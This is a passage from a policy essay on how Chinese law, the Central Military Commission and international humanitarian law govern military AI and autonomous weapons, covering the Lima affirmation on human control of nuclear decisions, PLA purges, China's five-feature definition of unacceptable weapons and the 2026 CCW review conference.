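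The Lima affirmation is a closer case. Xi is a head of state, the words were public and the subject is specific. But the leaders affirmed a "need", and the Chinese text uses 应, "should", whereas France had announced what it would do. The circumstances also suggest that the affirmation was not a legal promise. In 1986, in a border dispute between Burkina Faso and Mali, the court refused to treat a remark by Mali's president to a news agency as binding. It reasoned in part that the two countries could have made a formal agreement if they had wanted to be bound. China and the United States could also have made a formal agreement in Lima, but they did not.

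A joint statement can also be a treaty, whatever its title, if the parties used it to take on obligations. "Affirmed the need" is weak evidence that they did, so the Lima meeting probably produced only a political commitment. Britain's "we will ensure" and India's "will remain under human control" sound more like undertakings, though neither government appears to have meant to create a legal duty to the rest of the world.

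France later moved its nuclear tests underground, which shows the risk of relying on a narrow promise even when it is binding. When New Zealand returned to the court in 1995 to challenge the underground tests, the judges dismissed the request because the 1974 judgment had dealt only with tests in the atmosphere. If the Lima affirmation were law, a court would probably read it just as narrowly, as covering the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the software that warns of an attack.

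There is a much stronger case that China's no-first-use pledge is binding. China has repeated it publicly since 1964, in specific terms and to the whole world. In October 2026 its disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, told a UN committee that China "undertakes" (承诺) not to use nuclear weapons first, and that this policy has not changed and will not change. Xinhua reported that Li also described the policy as a practical step in carrying out China's NPT obligations.

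There are two reasons for doubt. Li called no first use a policy, and governments are normally free to change policies. China has also spent decades asking the other nuclear powers for a no-first-use treaty, which suggests Chinese officials think a treaty would do something their declaration does not, though they may just want the other powers to be bound as well. Still, a lawyer who wanted to hold China responsible for a launch on a false AI warning would have a stronger case based on this pledge than on anything China has said about AI.

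It would be hard to bring a case over China's or the United States' statements on human control to an international court. Neither country accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so another country could normally sue either of them there only with the defendant's consent or under a treaty that gave the court the power to hear the case.

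## Whether Party command and military law limit the use of AI

Other governments would struggle to take China to court over its statements on human control, so a rule with legal force would have to come from inside China. Chinese law is quite specific about who commands the armed forces, but it contains almost no limits on what those commanders may do with AI.

### Who the law puts in charge

China formally has two CMCs. The Party's Central Committee selects one right after each Party congress, and the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, selects the other at its first meeting, according to the Asia Society. The same people normally sit on both, except for a few months during a handover. Xi therefore commands the PLA as both a Party leader and a state official, and in practice it doesn't matter which commission an order came from.

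Under the *Constitution of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2018), the CMC leads the armed forces and follows a "chairperson responsibility system", in which the chair makes the final decision. The premier runs the State Council, China's cabinet, on the same principle. But the constitution and the *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2023) place the cabinet under much closer supervision than the CMC.

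| Form of supervision | State Council | CMC |
|---|---|---|
| The NPC can remove its leader | Yes | Yes |
| Its leader can serve only two consecutive terms | Yes | No limit stated |
| It must report on its work to the NPC | Yes | No; the chair is only "responsible" to the NPC |
| It must answer formal inquiries from NPC deputies | Yes | Not mentioned |
| The national audit office checks its departments' spending | Yes | Not mentioned |
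| It must file its regulations with the NPC's Standing Committee | Yes, within 30 days | Not mentioned |
| The Standing Committee can annul its regulations | Yes | Not mentioned |

The gaps in the right-hand column are only partial exemptions. The Standing Committee, which acts for the legislature between its annual sessions, has a general power to oversee the CMC's work. The legislature can also set up an investigation committee, and all state organs concerned must then supply the data it needs. The legislature could legally use this power to find out what software the Rocket Force uses to assess missile warnings, but there is no public sign that it has ever tried. Xi leads the Party, which leads the legislature, so deputies would in effect need his permission to investigate him.

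The constitution also gives the NPC the power to decide on war and peace. When the NPC is not in session, its Standing Committee can declare a state of war if the country comes under armed attack or has to honour a defence treaty. The texts don't support the conclusion that the legislature has to approve a nuclear launch. The *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (National People's Congress, 2020) gives the CMC "unified command" of the armed forces and does not make that command depend on a declaration of war. Under China's criminal code, wartime also includes any period when troops have received combat missions or come under sudden attack. The People's Republic has never formally declared war, as *The Content and Context of Chinese Military's New Authority* (NPC Observer, 2023) notes, although its soldiers have fought in Korea and Vietnam.

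The National Defence Law also puts the CMC in charge of military strategy, weapons and equipment, regulations, appointments and discipline. If the PLA wanted software to rank incoming missiles by threat, the CMC would decide whether to have it, write the rules for using it and punish officers who broke them. The law's articles on state bodies and the armed forces do not mention AI or nuclear weapons. Article 4 requires defence work to uphold the "military strategy guideline for a new era". The CMC does not publish its guidelines, so most people who must follow this one cannot read it.

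Under Article 21 of the same law, the Communist Party leads the armed forces, and under Article 23 the armed forces must observe the constitution and other laws. The Party's own term, "absolute leadership", is stronger and means that the PLA answers to the Party alone and may not develop loyalties to anyone else, including its own generals. On paper, the duties to follow the Party and to obey the law are compatible, because the constitution also requires all political parties to obey the law. If the two duties conflicted, no court could settle the matter, because the power to interpret the constitution belongs to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which the Party also leads.

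### Rules the military writes for itself

Article 117 of the Legislation Law allows the CMC to make "military regulations", which apply within the armed forces. The theatre commands and the PLA's services can write their own "military rules", which rank below these regulations. A 2023 amendment brought the list of these bodies into line with the PLA's reorganization after 2016, according to NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023). The Rocket Force could therefore write a rule on when a missile crew may rely on software. But the rule would have to accord with the CMC's "decisions, and orders" as well as its regulations, so a single CMC order could override it.

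The law also lets the CMC ask the Standing Committee to review a State Council regulation that the CMC thinks conflicts with the constitution, but no article lets the State Council ask for a review of the CMC's regulations.

Still, the CMC has to make its regulations "in accordance with the Constitution and laws", and there is some evidence that it takes this seriously. For years, joint regulations by the CMC and the State Council governed the ranks of enlisted soldiers, although the constitution reserves rules on military ranks for the Standing Committee. In 2022 the CMC asked the Standing Committee to legislate, and it did.

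In a second case, military rules may have conflicted with national law. In 2007 the PLA's General Political Department, which then ran military justice, issued rules on wartime criminal cases but never published them. One Chinese scholar wrote that some of them conflicted with the national Criminal Procedure Law, and another thought that the department might have exceeded its powers. In February 2023 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (2023) allowed the military to adjust how it applies that law in wartime, including the provisions on jurisdiction, defence lawyers, investigation and trial. It left the details to the CMC, which must keep to the law's basic principles. NPC Observer suggests that one unstated purpose may have been to fix the legal problem with the 2007 rules.

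If that is right, the CMC went to the legislature to strengthen its legal position, which suggests that it is not indifferent to law. But by then the military had operated for about 15 years under secret rules that may have contradicted a public law. NPC Observer doubts that outsiders will ever see the new rules either, because military authorities have no duty to publish their rules.

The CMC needed permission in 2023 because a statute already covered criminal procedure. No known statute covers the use of AI in military command, so the CMC can allow, restrict or forbid it without permission.

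Even the rules for making military rules are hard for outsiders to access. Xi signed a revised version in January 2024. According to the official announcement, reported in Xinhua's *Xi signs order to promulgate revised regulations on military legislation* (2024), it has 85 articles in 13 chapters and is meant to standardize the system for military legislation. The authorities had not released the full text when Amber Wang covered it for the South China Morning Post.

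Some military regulations are public. In May 2025 the State Council and the CMC jointly published one on protecting important military industrial facilities, according to Global Times' *China unveils regulations on protecting military industrial facilities* (2025). They probably published it because civilians have to obey it and so need to know what it says. The CMC would have a similar reason to publish standards for the private companies that sell the PLA its AI, but not instructions meant only for officers.

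### Civilian AI law leaves the PLA out

China has regulated data and AI more actively than most countries, but its laws have usually left military matters to the CMC. Under Article 54 of the *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2021), the CMC sets separate rules for military data. The 2016 version of the Cybersecurity Law also left the protection of military networks to the CMC.

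Suppose a hospital and a missile brigade both train AI on sensitive records. If the hospital's records count as "important data", the hospital must name the people responsible for their security, assess the risks regularly and send reports to a regulator. If it fails to do so, the regulator can fine it up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). The missile brigade follows the CMC's measures instead. These might be stricter, since armies care a great deal about leaks, but a rule against leaks would not stop an officer from trusting a bad AI recommendation.

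The Cybersecurity Law gained an article on AI in January 2026. Library of Congress' *China* (2026) describes the amendment as affirming state support for AI development. The new Article 20 also commits the state to improving ethical norms for AI and strengthening "risk monitoring, assessment, and security regulation", according to the *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2025)* (National People's Congress, 2025). These are general aims for the government and do not oblige a commander to check anything before acting on an AI system's recommendation.

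The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company runs them. European lawmakers reasoned that national security is the responsibility of each member state and that international law is a better framework for military AI. If an army lent a system to the police for ordinary police work, the Act would apply to that use.

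The exclusion of military AI from civilian law does little to distinguish China from the EU. The important difference is who governs military AI instead. In China, the Central Military Commission (CMC) does, while in the EU the responsibility falls to 27 national governments, most of which have to answer questions in parliament about what their armed forces buy and do.

The PLA does not appear to have published a regulation specifically on AI. The closest recent candidate is a set of regulations on how the PLA plans, registers, shares and evaluates research in military theory. Xi signed the order for them in January 2026, and they took effect on 1 March (Xinhua, *Xi signs order to promulgate regulations on military theory work*, 2026). Tang (2026), in *PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare*, finds that they fundamentally change how the PLA develops theory, with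 more control from above and a clearer division of labour.

These regulations do not limit what a commander may do with AI, but they may change how outsiders should read PLA writing about it. Sceptics rely heavily on articles in which officers imagine algorithms planning battles. If the CMC now manages theoretical work more closely, an article from late 2026 may be somewhat better evidence of official thinking than one from 2020, though it would still not be an order.

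China may well have an internal regulation on AI. Such a regulation would be consistent with the South China Morning Post's report that China forbids AI to lead the armed forces. Without the text, however, outsiders cannot tell what happens to an officer who ignores it.

### Leninist, Soviet and older roots

The Party founded its army in 1927, 22 years before it founded the state. Mao's rule of 1938 that "the Party commands the gun" was meant to guard against generals who might one day act independently of the Party. The Party took its method of control largely from the Soviet Red Army, which placed political commissars beside its commanders. The Soviet Union gave commanders sole authority in 1942, but the PLA still has commissars who share authority with the commander, and Party committees that make the important decisions in each unit.

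This could slow the adoption of AI in command, because at least two people must be comfortable relying on it. But commissars are there to keep a unit loyal, and they have no special ability to notice a program's errors, such as identifying a fishing boat as a frigate.

China's first constitution, in 1954, also borrowed heavily from the Soviet one, and the present constitution keeps the basic design. All state power formally runs through the legislature, which can also interpret the laws it passes. Prosecutors belong to a separate branch, the procuratorate. The courts decide cases but cannot strike down a statute or a CMC regulation, so a soldier who thought an AI targeting rule was unconstitutional could not get a judge to cancel it.

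Since 2014, when the Party leadership made "governing the country by law" the theme of its annual meeting, Xi has pressed the PLA to run itself by law too. In 2021 the Party raised this to a "strategy to govern the military according to law". NPC Observer counted at least ten pieces of military legislation in the five years to 2023, on subjects including veterans, reservists, the coast guard and military facilities. None was mainly about weapons technology or how commanders make decisions.

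"Governing by law" here mostly means that the military should have clear, complete and up-to-date rules, and that soldiers should follow them. One stated aim of the Standing Committee's 2023 decision on wartime justice was to increase the armed forces' "ability to win in combat through legal institutions". This is a sensible aim, since an army that writes down who may switch on an autonomous drone will probably have fewer accidents than one that relies on custom. But the leadership uses this kind of law to control the army, and never intended it to limit the leadership's own power.

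Confucian thinkers wanted virtuous rulers who taught by example, while their rivals, the Legalists, wanted rulers to govern through strict laws, rewards and punishments. People sometimes trace the modern PLA's moral education for officers and its fierce discipline campaigns to these traditions. Similar practices are easy to find in any army, including among Prussian sergeants who believed in punishment without having studied Legalism, so the resemblance is weak evidence of ancient Chinese roots.

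The texts contain a few possible traces of ancient Chinese philosophy. Article 8 of the Legislation Law calls for "integrating the rule of law and the rule by virtue", which sounds Confucian, and Xi has quoted Han Fei on the strength of states that uphold the law. But Article 4 of the National Defence Law, which lists the thinkers who are to guide national defence, starts with Marx and Lenin, ends with Xi, and includes no ancient philosophers.

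When a leader quotes a classical text, it shows that he found the phrase useful. Evidence of influence would have to be closer to the rules, such as a drafter's explanation that traced a particular article to a classical idea. A comparison with Cuba could also help, because Cuba has a Leninist army and no Confucian or Legalist heritage. If the Cuban army and the PLA handle Party control and discipline in the same way, Han Fei is probably not the reason. Vietnam would be a poor test because it inherited both traditions. Until such evidence appears, the Leninist explanation is enough, and the classical one does not help predict what the PLA will let its machines do.

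### Can discipline do the work of law?

The PLA punishes disobedience severely, so one could argue that if the CMC orders that a person must approve every strike, officers will comply whatever the legal details. This argument is fairly strong for junior officers. A captain who let a drone choose its own targets against orders would risk losing their career and perhaps going to prison, and the captain's superiors would have strong reason to report it before somebody else did.

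The CMC has also been tightening supervision of senior officers. In May 2026 state media announced new measures on their education, management and supervision. Caixin's *China’s Military Issues New Rules to Tighten Oversight of Senior Officers* (2026) reports the announcement and describes the measures as a sign of Beijing's emphasis on political discipline.

Military discipline could enforce an order to trust the software as well as a strict rule on human control. Suppose a radar officer doubts an alert. If the officer overrules the program and is wrong, there will be a record of the officer ignoring a correct alert. If the officer accepts a false alert, many other people will have made the same mistake. An officer who fears punishment will usually accept the alert. Severe discipline could therefore make automation bias worse, unless the rules explicitly protect people who question the machine.

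Under CMC rules described by NPC Observer, a unit's political department and then its Party committee must approve major steps in a criminal investigation, such as opening a case or taking a soldier into custody. If a brigade's AI picked the wrong target and killed civilians, the brigade's own Party committee might have to decide whether to open a case. The same committee might have chosen to rely on the software. Military lawyers in other countries also worry about commanders influencing investigations into their own units. Outside scrutiny is one remedy, but the PLA has little of it.

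Above all, Xi can use discipline to stop a general from automating too much, but nobody can use it to stop him from doing the same.

The best-known case of Chinese officers resisting their leaders was in 1989. According to CSIS's *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military*, senior generals and serving commanders at first opposed military intervention, and troops moved on Tiananmen Square only after weeks of resistance inside the PLA. The resistance did not stop the killing, and over the next three years the leadership replaced six of the seven regional commanders and reduced the CMC from ten members to four.

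Reluctant officers were a check that no law provided for. A leader who remembers 1989 as a dangerous moment of disloyalty might see an advantage in machines, which lack that reluctance. This counts against the argument that leaders who want tight control over nuclear weapons will always distrust automation. They have reason to fear that a program will fire without an order, but they might also fear that a crew will refuse one.

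### How different is the United States?

An American president also faces no legal veto at the moment of launch. The Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief. Congress's power to declare war would be little use in the half hour before missiles land, and the courts would be even slower. In December 1990 a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit by 54 members of Congress who wanted to stop President George H. W. Bush from attacking Iraq without their approval. He ruled that the case was premature because Congress as a whole had not yet taken a position.

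American officers have a legal duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders. In November 2017 Robert Kehler, a retired general who had led US Strategic Command, told a Senate committee that this duty applies to nuclear orders. When a senator asked what would happen after a refusal, Kehler said he did not know exactly. The duty is not a reliable check on a determined president.

In Section 1638 of the 2025 defence act, Congress said only that AI "should not compromise" the need for "positive human actions" in the "execution" of the president's nuclear decisions, as quoted by the Arms Control Association. "Execution" means what happens after the president has decided, so the principle covers the transmission of the order and the launch, but not the warning that led the president to give it. Xi and Biden's affirmation in Lima covers the decision itself. A government could respect both and still let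 AI assess the warning without a human check. The Trump administration has also promised to keep a human in the loop for "informing" the president's decisions, which is more than Congress wrote into law.

The larger difference between the two countries is in oversight during the years before any launch. Members of Congress can argue that "should" in section 1638 ought to be "shall" and try to change it in the next annual defence act. They can also call a general to testify about a warning system and refuse to fund it if the answers are poor. Much of this happens in private, and Congress often gives the military what it asks for. But an American official who wants to automate part of nuclear command has to expect questions from people the president cannot dismiss, whereas Xi can dismiss anyone in a position to question his generals.

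### The purge and Lim's argument about AI

Xi has dismissed many of those generals. The current wave of dismissals began in July 2023 with the leaders of the Rocket Force and has included several dozen generals and admirals, according to the China Leadership Monitor. Nine officers were removed in October 2025, including He Weidong, a vice chairman of the CMC. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, who formally lost their CMC seats in August.

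Lim connects this purge to AI, starting from a count of PLA Daily articles that give human commanders the last word. There was about one such article for every 21 mentioning AI in 2018, and one for every 16 in 2025, so they have become a little more common relative to coverage of AI.

The count comes from searching about 57,000 articles on AI, command or Party control for phrases such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop". The results are easy to reproduce, but this method can miss an article that makes the point in unusual words and could include one that merely describes American policy. It also gives a front-page editorial the same weight as a short column.

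The newspaper's writers defend human command in operational terms more than 20 times as often as in terms of Party control. Their usual argument is about responsibility, and Lim mentions no article that cites a law or regulation instead. Lim also warns against reading too much into the ratio, because in the PLA a defence of the commander's role can have a political purpose even when the wording is purely military.

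Lim argues that Xi is removing the people whom the newspaper calls irreplaceable. Five of the six officers Xi appointed to the CMC in 2022 are gone. The sixth, Zhang Shengmin, made his career in discipline inspection and has never commanded troops in the field. Lim cites an estimate that only about a fifth of the PLA's key posts have permanent holders and nearly half have temporary ones. Lim points out that one meeting of the Party's Central Committee could refill the CMC, and concludes that Xi either accepts the damage to secure loyalty or no longer needs the commission because he runs the PLA through his personal staff. The CMC still appears to have only two members, which fits either explanation.

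On this reading, the purge shows that Xi distrusts human commanders, and the investment in AI shows a hope that machines can make up for their loss. Lim doubts that this will work, partly because the AI would learn from frightened officers' false reports. PLA Daily used the term for data fabrication 24 times in the first half of 2026, compared with six times in all of 2025. It also published 71 articles on AI and data quality in those six months. Lim searched in several ways but found no article that linked the purge to bad data for military AI. PLA writers may not have noticed the problem, but it seems much more likely that nobody could safely write in the CMC's newspaper that its chairman's campaign makes officers lie.

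The claim about bad data is persuasive, but the claim that AI is meant to replace the purged officers is weaker, mainly because Xi was already urging the PLA to speed up intelligentization in 2017, nearly six years before the first Rocket Force generals disappeared. The PLA would very probably be buying the same software today if Zhang Youxia were still in office.

There are also simpler explanations for the purge that don't involve AI. Official statements accused Zhang and Liu of challenging Xi's authority, and the Jamestown Foundation expects Xi to prefer loyal officers to more capable ones. If so, he is replacing officers with other officers. In December 2025, a month before the two generals were purged, he promoted two others to the PLA's highest active rank. Saunders's *PLA Autonomy and the Chinese Military Purges* examines the January purge as a question of how much independence Xi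 allows the PLA in military affairs. Yoon's *Xi Jinping’s latest purge and “Chinese characteristics”* objects to the Western habit of treating the purge as a shock and a sign that the CMC's power is crumbling.

Lim reports that Joel Wuthnow considers the disruption from the vacancies temporary. The CMC also shrank after 1989 and later leaders rebuilt it, which supports his view. Wuthnow worries more about the late 2020s, when he expects well-qualified new commanders to have less standing to contradict Xi.

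While the vacancies last, they show how few requirements the law sets for the CMC. The constitution lists a chair, vice chairs and members, but sets no minimum number and no quorum. A commission of only Xi and one vice chairman fits that list poorly, yet no article in the constitution or the National Defence Law makes its regulations invalid. The two men could adopt a strict rule on human control of AI at any time. They could also cancel one, and probably only the officers who had to follow it would find out.

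## How China applies the laws of war to autonomous weapons

The CMC can cancel its own regulations at any time, but not the laws of war. In 1983 China joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty that contains most of the modern rules on weapons and targets. The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it. China has therefore accepted more of this law than the United States has, but has published much less about how it applies the law.

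### What the law requires of an attacker

Three duties matter most for autonomous weapons. Distinction requires attackers to target only fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage" the attacker anticipates. Precautions include doing everything feasible to check the target, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm would be excessive. The United States accepts the core of these duties as customary law, so they bind it too.

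Suppose a commander sends an autonomous drone to destroy air-defence radars along a coast. The drone has to distinguish a military radar from one at an airport. Judging proportionality is harder, because the value of destroying a radar depends on the wider battle, and a bus full of children may have parked beside it since the drone took off. The commander can make part of this judgement in advance by confining the drone to a small area for half an hour. But if the bus arrives 20 minutes in, a person or a machine has to notice and stop the attack.

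How well software distinguishes targets also depends on where it is used. A program might recognise 98 percent of military radars and mistake 2 percent of civilian ones for military. Over a remote island with 50 military radars and 10 civilian ones, it would attack 49 military radars and probably no civilian ones. Near a busy port with 10 military radars and 1,000 civilian ones, many of them on fishing boats and merchant ships, it would attack about 10 military radars and 20 civilian ones, so about two thirds of the radars it attacked would be civilian.

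Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state, when it studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". A proper review of the drone would therefore cover ports as well as remote islands. If engineers later retrained the software, lawyers would need to review it again, because the first review would be poor evidence about the new version.

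Article 36 does not specify who should carry out the review or how, and it does not require a state to publish its procedure or conclusions.

### What the two countries have published

The Pentagon began legal reviews of new weapons in 1974, three years before the Protocol existed, and conducts them as a matter of its own policy. It also has a rule for autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon as the most commonly cited one.

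Under the 2023 version, most new autonomous weapons have to pass several checks:

1. Before formal development starts, lawyers review the weapon and three senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, decide whether to approve it.
2. Engineers test it in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts.
3. Before the armed forces receive it, lawyers review it again and senior officials decide whether to approve its use.

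The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior officials' approval if there is an urgent military need, but cannot waive the legal review. Some weapons don't need that approval, such as a supervised gun that defends a ship against a sudden salvo of missiles.

The directive sets out a procedure rather than a ban, and outsiders rarely see the legal reviews. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive, although since December 2023 Congress has required the defense secretary to report any change within 30 days. The directive's main advantage is that outsiders know which officials approved a weapon and can ask them why.

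China does not appear to have published anything comparable. In an April 2018 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, it said national weapons reviews help to some extent to prevent misuse and reduce harm to civilians. In its 2021 position paper on military AI, it urged countries to ensure that new weapons comply with international humanitarian law. Neither paper identifies who in the PLA reviews weapons, when they do it or whether they can reject one.

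China may have a review procedure that it has not published. Most parties to the Protocol have published little or nothing about their reviews, and SIPRI's 2017 collection of national review procedures covered only Western countries. The PLA must already have some process for approving new equipment, and an internal regulation could make a legal check part of it. But the public record would look the same if the PLA had never reviewed a weapon. China clearly has a duty to conduct these reviews, but outsiders cannot tell whether it does.

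Even fairly modest evidence would help, such as a PLA tender that requires the seller to supply a legal opinion, or a military lawyer's description of a weapon that failed legal review. The PLA could also explain its practice at events like the seminar on unmanned systems that its air force held in Zhuhai on 6 December 2026 for officials from more than 30 countries. A Chinese air force official at the seminar called for coordination on rules and exchanges of experience, according to Xinhua's *Chinese Air Force calls for peaceful development of unmanned intelligence* (2026). The air force could describe who reviews a new drone, and at what stage, without revealing anything about the drone.

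### The five features of an unacceptable weapon

China has said much more about which autonomous weapons the world should ban. The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members add a separate protocol for each type of weapon they restrict. In 2016 China supported a protocol on lethal autonomous weapons modelled on the ban on blinding lasers. On 13 April 2018 its delegation told the CCW's expert group that it wanted a short protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. No other permanent member of the UN Security Council had called for such a ban.

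The proposal covered only the use of the weapons, so countries could still develop and build them. Kania pointed out that, on the same day, China's air force released details of a contest for autonomous drone swarms.

The April 2018 paper listed five features of the weapons China had in mind. They are easiest to understand when applied to a loitering munition, a drone with a warhead that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. Suppose a PLA brigade launches one with orders to attack any air-defence radar in a certain area over the next two hours. Nobody approves the target it picks, but an operator can recall it until the final dive.

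| Feature | What China means by it | Does the munition have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries enough explosive, or has other means, to kill | Yes |
| Full autonomy | Humans do not intervene or exercise control at any point in the task | Arguably not, since the operator can recall it |
| No means of termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | No |
| Indiscriminate effect | It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, it looks for radars |
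| Self-evolution | It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what humans expect | No, its software is fixed |

If the ban covers only weapons with all five features, it does not cover the munition. That would be true even if the brigade removed the recall link, because the munition would still search only for radars and would not learn.

China's wording supports the view that all five characteristics are necessary. The paper says that such weapons should include the five characteristics but not be limited to them. A weapon must have every characteristic on the list to count, so a longer list would cover fewer weapons. The opposite reading, that any one characteristic is enough, cannot be right, because lethality is one of the five and every rifle is lethal. China could have banned weapons with a dangerous combination of two or three characteristics, such as full autonomy and no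 means of termination, but the paper does not single one out.

Hepworth and colleagues call the 2018 criteria "technologically and logically implausible", which is harsh but basically correct. No sensible commander would want a weapon that kills regardless of its target and cannot be stopped, if only because it might kill the people who launched it. The law also already prohibits weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, so China's ban would add very little.

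In 2022 China refined its position by dividing autonomous weapons into two groups. Unacceptable weapons have the five features, and China says states should ban them. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, but they must stay under human control, people must be able to suspend them at any time, and they must comply with distinction, proportionality and precautions. In 2024, according to Saalman, China stressed that sorting weapons into these groups requires a legal instrument. This makes sense because, without one, each government could classify its own weapons and would presumably judge them all acceptable.

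The loitering munition is in the acceptable group until an enemy jams its recall link. If that happens half an hour into the flight, the munition will search for targets for another 90 minutes and nobody can stop it. It then no longer meets the conditions for an acceptable weapon, but it doesn't fit the unacceptable group either, because it does not kill at random or evolve. China has not explained what rule would apply to it.

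An engineer could fix this by making the munition fly home when it loses contact. If China really required that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time, its designers would have to do something similar. That requirement would be stricter than the American one. Under the 2023 US directive, weapons should finish their attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise stop or request operator input. A jammed munition could meet that standard by staying inside its area for the full two hours. But China left the demand for suspension out of its April 2025 submission to the UN, so it is unclear how firmly China holds to it.

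### Why China wants a narrow definition

Chinese diplomats say that arms control has to balance humanitarian concerns against countries' legitimate security needs, a position China repeated in its November 2025 working paper for the CCW. They have also argued for protecting peaceful uses of the technology. There is a sensible argument for keeping any ban somewhat narrow. Navies have used automatic guns against incoming missiles for decades, and a ban on every weapon that selects and fires at a target by itself would cover those guns. Requiring an officer to approve each shot could get a ship's crew killed.

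But that argument justifies exempting defensive guns, not limiting the ban to weapons that evolve beyond human understanding. Critics suspect that China wants to keep its own drones outside the ban, which is a simpler explanation, and the PLA's interest in swarms gives China an obvious reason to do so.

China could have both motives, and the definition would look the same either way. The best test of its motives is whether it would accept a wider definition that most other countries wanted. CCW members came close to testing this in 2026.

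### The 2026 review conference

In its *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs backed a legally binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons "when the conditions are mature". It wanted countries to agree first on what counts as such a weapon and what the rules should cover. A government that wanted to delay a treaty could do so for a long time by disagreeing about definitions.

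That excuse is weaker now. In September 2025 Brazil told the expert group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the group's draft text was good enough to start negotiations. A year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The draft also used a compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American term "judgement" with "control", the term China and many others favour. China could have blocked the group's final report but did not. The group adopted it by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to the chair's remarks in a UN transcript of a preparatory meeting.

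The CCW's members then met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November for their Seventh Review Conference. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a binding protocol within a year. Most countries supported a softer proposal that allowed until 2028. But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened during the last night. At about 2 a.m., the text called for countries to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

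The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to work on the text. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that countries will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but admitted that the glass might be half empty.

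China seems to have been one of the more helpful countries in the talks. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), citing the Guardian, lists it among those that "expressed support or willingness" for a new protocol. The United Kingdom, France, Germany and Japan reportedly preferred a non-binding agreement. "Support or willingness" is vague and the report is second-hand, but Løvold also blames Russia and the United States and does not mention any Chinese obstruction.

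China risked very little by giving its support, though, because Russia had blocked the conference's agenda on the first day and nobody could have expected a binding mandate to pass. China also insists that the CCW, where it too has a veto, is the most appropriate forum. Governments frustrated with the CCW have gone outside it before, to negotiate the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, and China joined neither. If supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons do the same, China's decision whether to take part will be much better evidence of its intentions than its diplomats' statements in Geneva.

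Bot Mutiny reports that American delegates at the conference said Xi and Trump had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons when they met in Shenzhen that week. This fits Bessent's claim that the two leaders talked about military decisions, but both accounts come from the US government.

### Summits and UN votes

China has mostly declined to sign the non-binding documents produced by the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). It may have signed the first, a general call to action issued in The Hague in February 2023. Reuters reported at the time that China and the United States had both signed, but Saalman lists China among the countries that did not join the 58 signatories.

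China did not endorse the more detailed blueprint from the Seoul summit in September 2024, which 63 countries supported. The blueprint called for human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons. Two months later in Lima, Xi affirmed human control only over the decision itself. China may have objected to the wider nuclear wording or simply disliked a process organized by American allies, and the timing fits both explanations.

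At the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a list of 20 principles, Reuters reported. Neither China nor the United States signed. The principles were moderate and included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, testing and training.

In UN votes on autonomous weapons, China has usually abstained or avoided voting no. Most of these votes take place in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. In the committee's first vote on the subject, in 2023, 164 countries voted in favour, 5 voted against and 8 abstained, including China, according to the United Nations. In 2025 the committee voted separately on many paragraphs of a similar resolution. China abstained on at least six of them, according to the UN voting record, and the United States voted for all six.

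The committee voted again on 29 October 2026, on whether the CCW should "advance to negotiations". *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports 163 votes in favour, 5 against and 9 abstentions. China was not among the five states that voted no, which were the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel.

China also did not vote against a broader resolution on military AI in November 2025, which the committee passed by 166 to 5. The United States voted against it. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, notes that Washington had supported a similar text a year earlier. The American delegation now argued that the resolution risked creating a "global governance regime" with centralized control over AI.

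On the same day, the committee approved a Mexican resolution on AI in nuclear command by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. It was the General Assembly's first attempt to deal with the subject, and it called on nuclear-armed states to act immediately to keep humans in ultimate control of nuclear weapons. Klare reports that the United States and Russia opposed it but does not say how China voted.

China has been more consistent than the United States, which supported the summit documents and the 2024 resolution before turning against both. This consistency is easy to maintain because abstaining commits China to nothing and lets it avoid offending either the countries that want a treaty or Russia, which doesn't.

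### How far the rules reach nuclear weapons

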